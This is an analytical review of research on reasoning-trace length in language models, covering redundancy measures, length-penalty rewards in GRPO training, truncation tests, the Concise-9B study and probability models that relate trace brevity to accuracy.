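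Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop, and that ordinary sampling hides this ability. Their experiment shows that a model's probabilities contain useful information about where to stop, but not that the model has less searching to do. With four traces, the program samples up to 32 candidate steps for every step in the finished trace and discards the rest. The finished trace is short partly because most of the exploration took place outside it.

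The researchers also used SAGE in training, so that a model would write shorter traces under ordinary sampling. They used GRPO with eight outputs per problem, two from SAGE and six from ordinary sampling. Across six mathematics tests, the headline result was 44.1% fewer tokens and 2.1% higher accuracy. The 2.1% is the mean of three models' gains in percentage points, and the relative gain would be about 4%. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.05 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation, 2.15 for the 7-billion-parameter one and 0.15 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three, became much more concise but hardly any more accurate.

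SAGE is responsible for only part of this improvement. Ordinary GRPO on the same problems also cut tokens by about 28% and raised accuracy by about 1 point, averaged over the same three models. Its reward has no length term, but training limited each response to about 8,000 tokens. This puts some pressure on a model to be brief, because a response cut off at the limit usually can't earn the reward for a correct answer.

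After training with SAGE, fewer correct responses continued past the answer, and the ratio of the first correct step rose, so at least some of the shortening came from removing redundant text. In one example, the original model used 1,381 tokens, including several cross-checks, to solve a coordinate problem. The trained model solved it in 712.

### Interrupting the model

The ratio of the first correct step depends on when the answer appears in the text. Zhai and colleagues instead ask how early the model could have given the correct answer if interrupted. They cut a correct trace after its first step, close the reasoning, and make the model complete the sentence "The final answer is" in at most 64 tokens. They repeat this with more steps until the forced answer is correct. If that takes k of the trace's N steps, the redundancy is

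ρ = 1 − k/N.

Their 1,880 correct traces come from the four models in their study of trace length and accuracy. They used MATH-500 and GSM8K, and repeated the test with GPT-4o mini reading the partial traces in place of the model that wrote them. These are the results for MATH-500:

| Model | Redundancy, own forced answer | Redundancy, GPT-4o mini | Redundancy on the hardest level, own forced answer |
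| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.0% | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.0% | 60.2% | 84.7% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 61.3% | 52.0% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.9% | 31.0% | 82.6% |

Redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across both tests. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the correct traces.

One of DeepSeek-R1's traces is a clear case of repetition. The problem gives the domain of log x² as x < a or x > b and asks for a + b. The first of 86 steps establishes that x can be anything except 0, so a and b are both 0. In the other 85 steps, the model derives this again in several ways, discusses the logarithm's base and the possibility that the problem means the logarithm of 2 to base x, and returns to its original answer.

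In another DeepSeek-R1 trace, a high redundancy score covers more than repetition. The problem is to count the ways to seat people around a table when some of them must not sit together. The first of 141 steps only sets up the counting method, but the forced answer at that point is already correct, so the model must have done the calculation without writing it out. The redundancy is 99%, even though the later steps include the working that leads from the setup to the number. The later steps also include repeated counts and checks, which are closer to what people usually mean by redundant text.

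A forced answer therefore shows that the model could do without the remaining text, but not that the trace already contained the answer. GPT-4o mini often needed much more of Qwen3's trace than Qwen3 did, which is hard to explain if the early steps already stated the answer. GPT-4o mini may also be worse at mathematics, so its lower redundancy figures aren't exact either.

Not every long trace is padded. DeepSeek-R1 used 45 steps on a problem about converting between number bases, and its forced answer was wrong at every point before the end. Redundancy also falls as problems get harder in all four models. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps before its forced answer was correct at the easiest level, and 19 at the hardest.

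Zhai and colleagues also try to prove that a reward without a length term makes endless reasoning optimal. In their model, a solution needs K successful steps, and each attempted step succeeds with probability p. They argue that any model that stops after a finite time on average could do better by continuing. This is wrong if the model can detect when it has finished. With K = 3 and p = 1/2, a model that stops at its third success always solves the problem and takes six attempts on average. If the model can't detect when it has finished, another attempt always improves its chances. Even if it can, writing more afterwards doesn't lower its reward, so the reward doesn't favor stopping promptly unless a length penalty is added.

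### Leaving a correct answer

Extra text wastes tokens and can also make the answer wrong. *Thinking Past the Answer* separates verbose overthinking, where the final answer stays correct, from harmful overthinking, where the model could have given the correct answer earlier but ends with a wrong one. After every step, the researchers add a sentence saying that the model has suddenly got the answer, then record the answer it gives. The table gives their results for two text models on AIME 2025 and on the science questions of GPQA. The last column divides the third by the second.

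| Model and test | Correct at the end | Correct at some point | Correct answer lost | Share of correct answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% | 36% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% | 46% |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% | 28% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% | 24% |

These rates probably overstate how often a model abandons an answer it has worked out rather than guessed. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen3's traces average about 125 steps, so a trace has many chances to hit the right option by luck. Ten independent guesses would include it 94% of the time. The paper argues against this explanation because, in tests with images, harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24% of solved questions) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), and guessing would produce the opposite pattern. This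 is a reasonable argument against guessing as the main cause, although the two formats also contain different questions.

Lucky guesses are much less likely on AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999. But the AIME figures may be based on very few problems. Every percentage for Qwen3 is a multiple of 1/12 and every one for InternS1 is a multiple of 1/18, as they would be if the models were tested on 12 and 18 problems. If those were the counts, Qwen3 lost four correct answers and InternS1 lost six.

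The researchers also had another model classify the errors in 4,842 harmful traces from the tests with images. Calculation errors were not the most common type for any model on any test. Most traces went wrong because the model misread the image or revised its answer without a good reason.

### Whether the later text is useful checking

All of these measurements use the correct answer to decide where a trace could have stopped, but the model doesn't have that answer. In Huang and colleagues' example, the model had a candidate answer at token 500 and may have needed the next 452 tokens to find out whether it was right. A check that confirms a correct answer doesn't change it, so every such check counts as redundant, even if it was sensible to make.

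Chen and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.4% on MATH-500. If its first solution was correct on only 92% of the problems it eventually solved, stopping there would have roughly tripled its error rate, from 3.6% to about 11%. This is close to the worst case their figure allows, but it shows that text after the first solution can be unnecessary in most traces and still prevent a large share of mistakes.

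Simple stopping rules that don't use the answer key reduce accuracy. *Thinking Past the Answer* tested a rule that ends a trace once the forced answer has stayed the same for several steps. Waiting for five steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for only two steps cut it to 5.1 and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended with the same number. This removed 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because R1 often restates an intermediate result before the final calculation. SAGE also works without an answer key and does better, but it chooses among several candidate traces.

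Whether checking pays also depends on how often the first answer is right. Let p be the chance that it is right, f the share of wrong first answers that further reasoning corrects, and h the share of right ones that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)f − ph.

On the rebus puzzles in *AhaPro*, Qwen 3.8 Max corrected about 23% of its wrong first answers and abandoned about 6% of its right ones. At those rates, reconsidering would raise accuracy by about 8 points if half of the first answers were right, but lower it by nearly 4 points if 92% were right. The real loss on easy problems should be smaller, because a model is probably less likely to abandon a right answer when the problem is easy. Still, reconsidering can help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones.

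Useful checking should therefore occur mostly where the first answer is doubtful, but Chen and colleagues found that two models repeated their answers more on easy problems, where they had less reason to doubt them. On the two easiest levels of MATH-500, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 solutions per problem and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6. On the two hardest levels, the averages were 3.0 and 3.9.

A useful check should be able to expose a mistake, as subtraction can when used to check an addition. Writing the same sum again may catch a copying slip but usually won't reveal other mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that a second solution introduced a new strategy only 50% of the time, and later solutions did so even less often.

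The most direct test of checking is whether it catches a wrong candidate answer, and often it doesn't. The models that Zeng and colleagues prompted to continue rarely corrected a wrong answer. The incorrect solutions that Cheng and colleagues supplied to gpt-oss-120b lowered its accuracy, despite the instruction to check them first.

Training can shorten a model's responses while keeping some of the checking. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview to prefer responses that kept the first correct solution and one further round of checking over its longest responses. This cut its output on MATH-500 by 48.6% while maintaining accuracy, so most of this model's checking beyond that round probably did not make its answers more accurate.

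## Shortening that cuts off the search

Cutting redundant text leaves a model's search intact. Truncation can also shorten a trace, but it ends the search before the model finds what it would have found by continuing. If System A had stopped after 2,000 of its 3,000 tokens on the n² + 45 problem, before it reached the factorisation, its trace would have been a third shorter and its answer at best a guess. Both kinds of shortening may leave accuracy unchanged on problems that a model solves quickly, but their effects differ on problems that need a long search.

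### Ways of changing a trace's length

The bluntest method is a token limit. In budget forcing, a program interrupts the trace at a set number of tokens and forces the model to answer. A program can also lengthen a trace by adding "Wait" where the model would have stopped, as Zeng and colleagues did. Early stopping ends a trace when the model appears to have its answer, for example when several forced answers in a row agree. An instruction to be brief lets the model decide what to leave out.

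*BFS-PO* (Parascandolo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two of these methods on Qwen3-1.7B. A hard limit lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 49.8% on MATH-500 and from 47.5% to 25.0% on AMC 2023, a high-school contest. An instruction to be brief lowered accuracy only to 60.4% and 45.0%, but it saved about 12% of tokens on MATH-500, compared with about 24% for the hard limit.

Developers can also train a model to write less. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three widely used methods. ThinkPrune cuts off every training attempt at a fixed number of tokens. L1 takes a target length from the user and lowers the reward when an attempt is longer or shorter than that. A group length penalty compares each attempt's length with those of the shortest and longest attempts at the same problem, and never rewards a wrong answer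 for being short.

*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) argues that "true intelligence manifests as compression" and that shorter reasoning indicates an ability the model has internalised. It also reports that hard truncation fails catastrophically, so even on this view a short trace indicates internalised ability only if the right kind of training produced it.

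### What a length penalty rewards

The simplest length penalty subtracts the same amount for every token:

r = c − wL,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens and w is a weight. This penalty is absolute: it applies to every attempt, even if the model has never solved the problem. A correct-only bonus gives wrong answers nothing and pays right answers more if they are short:

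r = c + bc(1 − L/M),

where M is the length limit and b is the largest possible bonus. *ShorterBetter* measures each attempt against a target L*, which is the length of the shortest correct attempt in the group, or the group's average length if no attempt is correct:

r = αc − β|L − L*|.

The table applies the three rules to two invented problems with four attempts each. M is 5,000 tokens, w is 0.00006, b is 0.3, and α and β are 2 and 0.001, as in ShorterBetter. Each figure is the advantage GRPO calculates, so a positive figure makes similar attempts more likely. For example, under the absolute penalty, the right answer with 3,000 tokens has a reward of 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. The group's mean reward is 0.335 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the answer's advantage is +1.13.

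| Attempt | Absolute penalty | Correct-only bonus | ShorterBetter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem 1: 1,000 tokens, wrong | −0.92 | −1.00 | −1.18 |
| Problem 1: 2,000 tokens, wrong | −1.06 | −1.00 | −0.51 |
| Problem 1: 3,000 tokens, right | +1.13 | +1.11 | +1.52 |
| Problem 1: 5,000 tokens, right | +0.85 | +0.88 | +0.17 |
| Problem 2: 1,000 tokens, wrong | +1.18 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Problem 2: 2,000 tokens, wrong | +0.51 | 0 | +0.63 |
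| Problem 2: 3,000 tokens, wrong | −0.17 | 0 | +1.26 |
| Problem 2: 5,000 tokens, wrong | −1.52 | 0 | −1.26 |

On problem 1, the absolute penalty does little harm, because the difference between right and wrong outweighs the difference in length. On problem 2, where every attempt fails, the rewards differ only because of length. The shortest failure gets an advantage of +1.18, more than either right answer gets on problem 1. Reducing the weight w doesn't help, because the differences between the four rewards and their standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same.

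An absolute length penalty can train a model to stop searching too early. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and only with a long trace. In groups of 16 attempts, 85% will contain no right answer, and each of those groups makes short failures more likely and the long successful attempt even rarer. These groups have no effect if only correct answers can earn the bonus for brevity.

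A model's average reward can rise as its accuracy falls. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, was trained with w = 0.005, its average response to GSM8K problems shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens over 50 training steps, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Putting those averages into the formula gives a reward of 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 before training and 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 after it.

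In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B with different rewards under otherwise identical conditions. The table gives accuracy, with the average token count in brackets.

| Reward | Training steps | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0 | 88.8% (5,553) | 30.0% (13,298) |
| Correctness only | 1,000 | 88.8% (4,091) | 33.3% (11,836) |
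| Absolute penalty | 400 | 86.8% (3,279) | 30.0% (11,643) |
| Absolute penalty | 1,200 | 68.0% (561) | 0.0% (1,810) |
| Correct-only bonus | 1,200 | 84.4% (2,255) | 10.0% (8,191) |
| ACOER | 1,200 | 88.4% (2,134) | 36.7% (8,922) |

After 400 steps, the absolute penalty seemed to have removed mostly padding, since the model used 41% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and scored only 2 points lower. By step 1,200, it solved no AIME problems. Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which keeps the advantages from shrinking as the wrong attempts become more alike in length, so even a trivial difference in length has the full effect. They overstate the problem when they claim that the advantages grow without limit. In a group of two, both advantages always have size 1, however close the lengths are.

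The correct-only bonus was safer, but it still reduced accuracy, especially on hard problems. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points on MATH-500 and from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems. In a second run with the same rule, MATH-500 accuracy collapsed to 59.6%, with 591 tokens per problem. The rule encourages shorter traces only on problems the model can solve, but the model probably learns to stop early on others too.

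ACOER, the method Lee and colleagues propose, also gives a bonus only for correct answers, and it reduces the bonus when accuracy starts to drop. It did much better, although accuracy on the hardest level of MATH-500 still fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. All these results come from one small model, mostly with a single training run per rule. Other papers report similar failures. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), explicit penalties led to truncated, incorrect outputs, and in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a uniform penalty on each step severely lowered accuracy on AIME.

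### Learning from the shortest correct attempt

When every attempt at a problem fails, ShorterBetter favours those nearest the average length rather than the shortest, as on problem 2 in the table of advantages. The developers also tried targeting the shortest attempt in such cases, and training collapsed within 100 steps. But the length penalty cancels the whole reward for a correct answer that runs 2,000 tokens over the target, and a correct answer longer than that scores less than a wrong answer of the target length.

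The method cut the output of R1's 7-billion-parameter distillation by more than half. On AIME, the average fell from 11,382 tokens to 5,288, and accuracy rose from 36.7% to 53.3%. On OlympiadBench, tokens fell by 56% and accuracy fell from 52.0% to 50.7%. The model answered each problem once, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Given its average length on AIME, the original model probably hit that limit on some attempts, so the accuracy gain there may partly come from finishing within it.

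To find out what the shortening removed, the developers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label every sentence in traces on MATH. The share of verification and self-correction fell by 14.1 percentage points and the share of exploring alternatives by 3.9, while the share of steps that appear in the final solution rose by 15.6. The traces were also less than half as long, so the model explored alternatives far less than before, even though their share fell only slightly.

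BFS-PO changes which attempts the model learns from. For each problem, the program samples eight attempts and picks the shortest correct one. It finds the token in that attempt where the model's uncertainty was highest, returns to that point and samples eight new continuations. After doing this three times, it has 32 attempts, many of them variations on the shortest correct ones. The program discards a problem if the initial attempts are all wrong, so these problems don't push the model toward shorter answers.

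BFS-PO also penalizes responses close to the length limit, but most of the shortening doesn't depend on this penalty. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B's responses went from 214 tokens to 151 with the penalty and to 167 without it, with almost the same accuracy. The model's short traces come from a much larger search during training.

With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Parascandolo and colleagues' BFS-PO raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.2% to 81.6% and cut its token use by 42%. Yet Lee and colleagues measured 88.8% for the original model with a limit of 16,384. The setups may differ in other ways, but the tighter limit probably understates what the original model can do. Parascandolo and colleagues' comparison therefore can't show whether their model lost accuracy on problems that need more tokens.

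*Correct, Concise and Complete* uses a narrower penalty, equal to the share of the trace that follows the first correct answer. Wrong answers get no penalty, and neither do traces that correct a mistake and then stop. Averaged over seven tests in mathematics and other fields, training with this penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's output by 28% and lowered its accuracy from 69.9% to 68.7%. Qwen3-32B's output shrank by 40%, and its accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%. Accuracy fell even though the penalty targets only text after the correct answer, perhaps because the model can't tell when its first answer is correct.

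### Four tests for lost ability

Average accuracy is a poor test for truncation, because most benchmark problems don't need a very long search. Four other measurements are more revealing.

Pass@k at large k shows whether a model can still reach answers that it rarely finds. Suppose training lowers the chance of solving a certain problem from 1% to 0.1%. Accuracy on one attempt hardly changes, and pass@4 only falls from 3.9% to 0.4%. Pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256, because the two ends can move in opposite directions. If c of n attempts are correct, its estimate is

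pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 correct attempts out of 256, pass@64 is about 58%.

If the pass@k curve doesn't change after training, the model has probably lost only padding. If pass@1 holds but pass@256 drops, some ways of reaching a solution have become rarer or disappeared. The length penalty may not be the cause, since training for reasoning often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k, according to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026). A fair test would compare the model with one trained the same way but without the penalty.

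Comparing the original and shortened models on hard problems with a large token budget tests for truncation more directly. A tight limit can hide the loss in accuracy because it also cuts off the original model's long attempts. If the original model solves more problems with the large budget, the shortened model is ending searches that would have succeeded. If both solve the same number, the missing text wasn't needed for those problems.

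Forcing the model to answer at regular intervals during a trace shows when it settles on its final answer. If the shortened model saves tokens mainly after that point, it is mostly checking less. If it saves them before that point, it is searching less or explaining its steps more briefly. Because the test compares each forced answer with the trace's own final answer, it also counts a trace as settled when it stops on a wrong answer that the model was about to correct.

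The last test uses problems that need more steps than any in the training set. Multiplication is suitable because the number of digits determines the number of steps. Researchers could train a model to be brief on numbers of up to six digits and test it on eight-digit numbers. A model that only dropped padding should write longer traces as the numbers grow. One that learned to stop at a certain length, or to leave out steps it can do internally on small numbers, should fail. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) uses this design to compare models that write reasoning traces with models that answer directly. The direct models failed quickly beyond the distances in their training data, while the models that wrote traces continued to perform well. The paper doesn't test models that have learned to shorten their traces.

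### Concise-9B

In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) ran versions of several of these tests on one model. Concise-9B is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B trained mostly on its own short correct solutions. In each of two training rounds, the current model attempted about 3,000 problems four times each, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Lorup kept the two shortest correct attempts at each problem, added a small number of answers that the model wrote after reading its four attempts, and trained the model on the result. Among 387 pairs of Qwen3.5-9B attempts at hard problems where only one attempt was right, the shorter one was right 60% of the time, so choosing short attempts fits how this model behaves.

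Concise-9B succeeds by the usual standard of using fewer tokens with little loss of accuracy. On 8,983 problems that were not in its training data, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, it used 66% as many tokens as the original model. Its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.2% for the original, a change of −0.20 points (95% interval −0.77 to +0.36).

Lorup then forced an answer after every 2,048 tokens of each trace. On the two problem sets used for this test, Qwen3.5-9B wrote an average of 5,137 tokens before its answer stopped changing and 7,506 after. Concise-9B wrote 4,538 before and 3,692 after, so 86% of the reduction came after the answer had stopped changing.

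Concise-9B also reached some answers sooner. When the original model was forced to answer at the lengths where Concise-9B stopped on the hard problems, it got 866 right, while Concise-9B got 930 right. Part of that gap arises because models tend to answer better when they finish on their own than when they are interrupted. Lorup estimated this part from further attempts by the original model. Subtracting it left a gap of 45 problems, which stopping earlier can't explain. Concise-9B may search more directly, or it may write the same steps in fewer words, and forced answers can't distinguish the two.

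The large-budget test is less favourable to Concise-9B. Lorup let every trace that had reached 32,000 tokens continue to 80,000. The table shows how many more or fewer problems Concise-9B solved than the original model. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level questions from many subjects.

| Hard problems | Number | Limit of 32,000 tokens | Limit of 80,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 279 | +3 | −15 |
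| Hard MATH problems | 397 | −5 | −5 |
| SuperGPQA | 600 | −2 | −5 |
| All | 1,276 | −4 | −25 |

The original model gained 32 problems from the extra room, and Concise-9B gained 11. In competition mathematics, Concise-9B went from slightly ahead to 15 problems behind, a loss of about 5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the total runs from 49 fewer problems to 1 fewer, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but a comparison with several attempts per problem also showed a loss. The training data may explain this, because it excluded correct attempts over 8,000 tokens, while the original model averages about 27,000 tokens on competition problems.

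On a separate set of 498 problems, pass@4 was 91.9% for the original model and 92.0% for Concise-9B. This suggests that Concise-9B can still find the answers that the original finds fairly often, but four attempts are too few to detect the loss of rare ones. Lorup didn't run a controlled test on problems with more steps than those in training.

Concise-9B still did far better than the original model with early stopping. The original model's score on the hard problems fell by 9.2 points when its traces were ended as soon as three forced answers agreed, and by 13.7 points when only two had to agree. Models often keep the same wrong answer for several thousand tokens before they correct it, so stopping when answers agree cuts off useful search along with the padding.

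How much this training can shorten a model's output depends on how wordy the model was beforehand. When Lorup applied the same training to Olmo-3-7B-Think, which already wrote fairly short traces, the model's output shrank by only 1 to 4%.

### Telling large models to be brief

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that an instruction to be brief raised large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points and lowered small models' by 3.1. The instruction allowed fewer than 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension, and it cut the large models' typical response from 197 tokens to 78. Hakim concludes that wordiness hides some of large models' abilities.

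The choice of problems makes that conclusion doubtful. Hakim first ran 31 models on 1,485 problems, then kept the 115 on which small models had beaten large ones, so the large models had already done badly on these problems with the standard prompt. Because the models always chose the most probable token, the condition without a brevity instruction largely repeated those failures. Almost any change to the prompt could have moved the large models back towards their usual accuracy. Testing a neutral rewording, or giving the brevity instruction on the 715 problems where large models did better, would show how much of the gain came from brevity.

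Only 13 of the 115 problems were mathematical word problems. On those, asking for brevity moved the large models from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead, a lead equivalent to one problem in 13. On questions about whether a passage supports a claim, brevity slightly widened the gap in favour of the small models. Asking for the answer alone, with no reasoning, made both groups less accurate. The models had no reasoning mode, so their "verbose" answers were a few hundred tokens long. The experiment shows that results from a standard prompt can understate what a model can do, but it is weak evidence about traces of 10,000 tokens.

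### Dropping an approach too soon

A model can also cut searches short within a long trace. *DeepCompress* (Liang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes underthinking, a term from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, as frequent and unstable switching between ideas on complex problems. A model with this habit might write down the factorisation for n² + 45, try one pair of factors, then go back to testing remainders and never return to the factorisation. *ShorterBetter* lists the early abandonment of promising paths among the common faults of long traces, but supports this with examples, not counts.

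Underthinking, in which a model abandons approaches before developing them far enough, makes the length of a trace harder to interpret. The failed-step fraction would be high in such a trace, just as it would if the model had correctly dropped several bad ideas. Telling the model to be brief could make underthinking worse, because the model needs to spend longer on one approach.

Liang and colleagues also show a possible drawback of preferring short attempts. They sampled 8,192 responses to each problem from two models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, sorted them by length into 16 groups, and calculated pass@1 and pass@32 within each group. Shorter groups did better on pass@1. On pass@32, the longer groups generally caught up or did better. The exception was the larger model on AIME 2025, where the longer groups needed 64 attempts to do so.

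Suppose a model's short attempts always solve six problems out of ten and never solve the other four, while its long attempts solve each of the ten half the time. Short attempts then have a pass@1 of 60%, compared with 50% for long ones. With 32 attempts per problem, the short ones still solve only six problems, while the long ones almost certainly solve all ten. Training that keeps only short attempts would raise the model's pass@1 but leave it unable to solve four of the problems.

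This led Liang and colleagues to reward short correct answers on problems that are easy for the model and long correct answers on problems that are hard for it. On MATH-500, their model scored the same as a 7-billion-parameter model trained without a length term (85.6%). On AIME 2025, it scored higher (19.6% against 13.1%).

*Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason why training for brevity might narrow what a model can solve. As a length penalty takes effect, the model's next-token choices become more predictable, so repeated attempts follow fewer routes. The paper's method rewards unpredictability on hard problems and penalises length only in correct answers. On AIME 2024, R1's 7-billion-parameter distillation scored 50.6% with 10,382 tokens. An ordinary length penalty brought it to 50.2% with 9,517 tokens, and one version of the paper's method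 brought it to 53.5% with 7,543. The paper also reports higher pass@k than training for length alone. That supports the explanation, but comparing two shortened models doesn't show how either differs from the original.

Traces can also be shortened without retraining the model. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal state as it writes, steering it away from states that tend to produce long-winded text. The paper reports that this can improve reasoning performance while using fewer tokens.

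## Short correct traces that come from luck or recall

The third premise of the argument from brevity is that a trace with little search shows that the model understood the problem. This premise can fail because the model may instead have been lucky, recalled the answer, or stopped early. A small calculation shows how easily luck can make correct traces shorter than incorrect ones.

### A blind search with a cut-off

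Suppose a model writes its trace in blocks of equal length. In each block, it has a 10% chance of finishing with the right answer and a 4% chance of finishing with a wrong one. Otherwise it goes on to the next block. If it hasn't finished after ten blocks, it stops, which counts as a wrong answer.

Of the attempts that finish in a given block, 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), or 71%, are correct. This share is the same in block one as in block nine, so a short finished trace is no more likely to be correct than a long one.

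The average lengths differ anyway. An attempt gets through a block without finishing 86% of the time, so it finishes in block k with probability 0.86ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.14, and never finishes with probability 0.86¹⁰, or 22%. Attempts that finish have an average length of

1/0.14 − 10 × 0.86¹⁰ / (1 − 0.86¹⁰) = 4.3 blocks,

whether they are right or wrong. Every correct attempt is one that finished, so correct traces average 4.3 blocks. The incorrect ones are a mixture. About 22.2% of all attempts finish with a wrong answer, after 4.3 blocks on average, and another 22.1% give up after ten. Together they average

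(0.222 × 4.3 + 0.221 × 10) / (0.222 + 0.221) = 7.1 blocks.

Correct traces are therefore 40% shorter, even though every attempt uses the same blind search. Choosing by length would also seem to work. The shortest of 20 attempts would be right 71% of the time, compared with 56% for a random one, because the shortest is almost never one that was abandoned.

This effect disappears if researchers leave out unfinished traces, because right and wrong attempts then both average 4.3 blocks. Hassid and colleagues left them out and still found that the longest attempts were much less accurate, so their result needs another explanation.

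### Good and bad starts

Attempts may also differ from the beginning. Suppose that half of them start well, with a 30% chance per block of finishing correctly and a 2% chance of finishing wrongly. The other half start badly, with a 2% chance of finishing correctly and a 10% chance of finishing wrongly. Within each half, accuracy still doesn't depend on length. Of the attempts that finish, 94% are right among those that started well and 17% among those that started badly. But attempts that start well tend to finish sooner, so bad starts make up a growing share of those still running.

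In block one, accuracy is

(0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.16 / 0.22 = 73%.

By block ten, only 0.68⁹ = 3.1% of the good starts are still running, compared with 0.88⁹ = 31.6% of the bad ones, and accuracy is

(0.031 × 0.30 + 0.316 × 0.02) / (0.031 × 0.32 + 0.316 × 0.12) = 33%.

| Attempts that finish in | Share that started well | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block 1 | 73% | 73% |
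| Block 3 | 61% | 64% |
| Block 5 | 49% | 54% |
| Block 10 | 21% | 33% |

Every attempt in the table finished, so leaving out unfinished traces doesn't remove this effect. The same numbers show why starting over can be better than continuing a long attempt. An attempt that has run for nine blocks has only a 9% chance of having started well, so its next block has a 4.5% chance of producing a right answer, compared with 16% for the first block of a fresh attempt.

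### When a good start is insight

On the n² + 45 problem, writing 45 as (m − n)(m + n) might be a good start. The model may start this way because it recognised the feature that makes the problem easy, or only because random sampling happened to produce that step.

Repeated sampling can help show whether a short correct trace began with a lucky opening or with one the model finds reliably. Researchers could collect many openings to the same problem and let the model continue several times from each. If some openings nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail, the choice of opening matters, and the share of good openings shows how reliably the model finds one. If a model opened with the factorisation half the time, only about 2 in 10,000 sets of 20 attempts would contain 18 or more such openings, so a count of 18 would practically rule out that rate.

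An intermediate count is harder to interpret. Suppose the model opens with the factorisation in half its attempts at n² + 45. If it does so equally often for 2n² + 45, where m² − 2n² doesn't factorise in whole numbers, the opening has nothing to do with the feature. If the share drops to 2%, the model is responding to the feature, though unreliably. I would call the second case partial insight, but a single trace that opens with the factorisation looks the same in both cases.

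If the model started with the factorisation every time, all its attempts would be correct, and a within-problem comparison would show no link between brevity and accuracy. The comparison therefore misses the model's most dependable insights.

### First Finish Search

*First Finish Search* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tests the simplest way of choosing by length, which is to take whichever of four attempts finishes first. The table gives the results on AIME, with the two 15-problem exams of 2025 combined.

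| Model and year | Single attempt | First to finish | Last to finish | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2024 | 75.0% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 63.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 70.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, 2024 | 71.7% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, 2025 | 71.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 30.0% | 23.3% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
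| DeepSeek-V3, 2025 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The method works very well for DeepSeek-R1. For Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft, the last attempt to finish did better than the first in both years. Results were mixed for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. Each year has 30 problems, so several of these gaps are only one or two problems.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' theorem. They assume that the lengths of correct traces follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and that the lengths of incorrect ones follow another with μ₂ and σ₂. If α is the share of attempts that are correct, a trace of length x is correct with probability

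1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) × (σ₁/σ₂) × e^(−D/2)), where D = ((x − μ₂)/σ₂)² − ((x − μ₁)/σ₁)².

For R1's 32-billion-parameter distillation, correct traces average 7,200 tokens and incorrect ones 15,400. With α = 0.5, the formula gives the reported 92% at a trace length of x = 0, which no real trace has. At 7,800 tokens, the average length of the attempts the method selects from this model, the formula gives about 73%.

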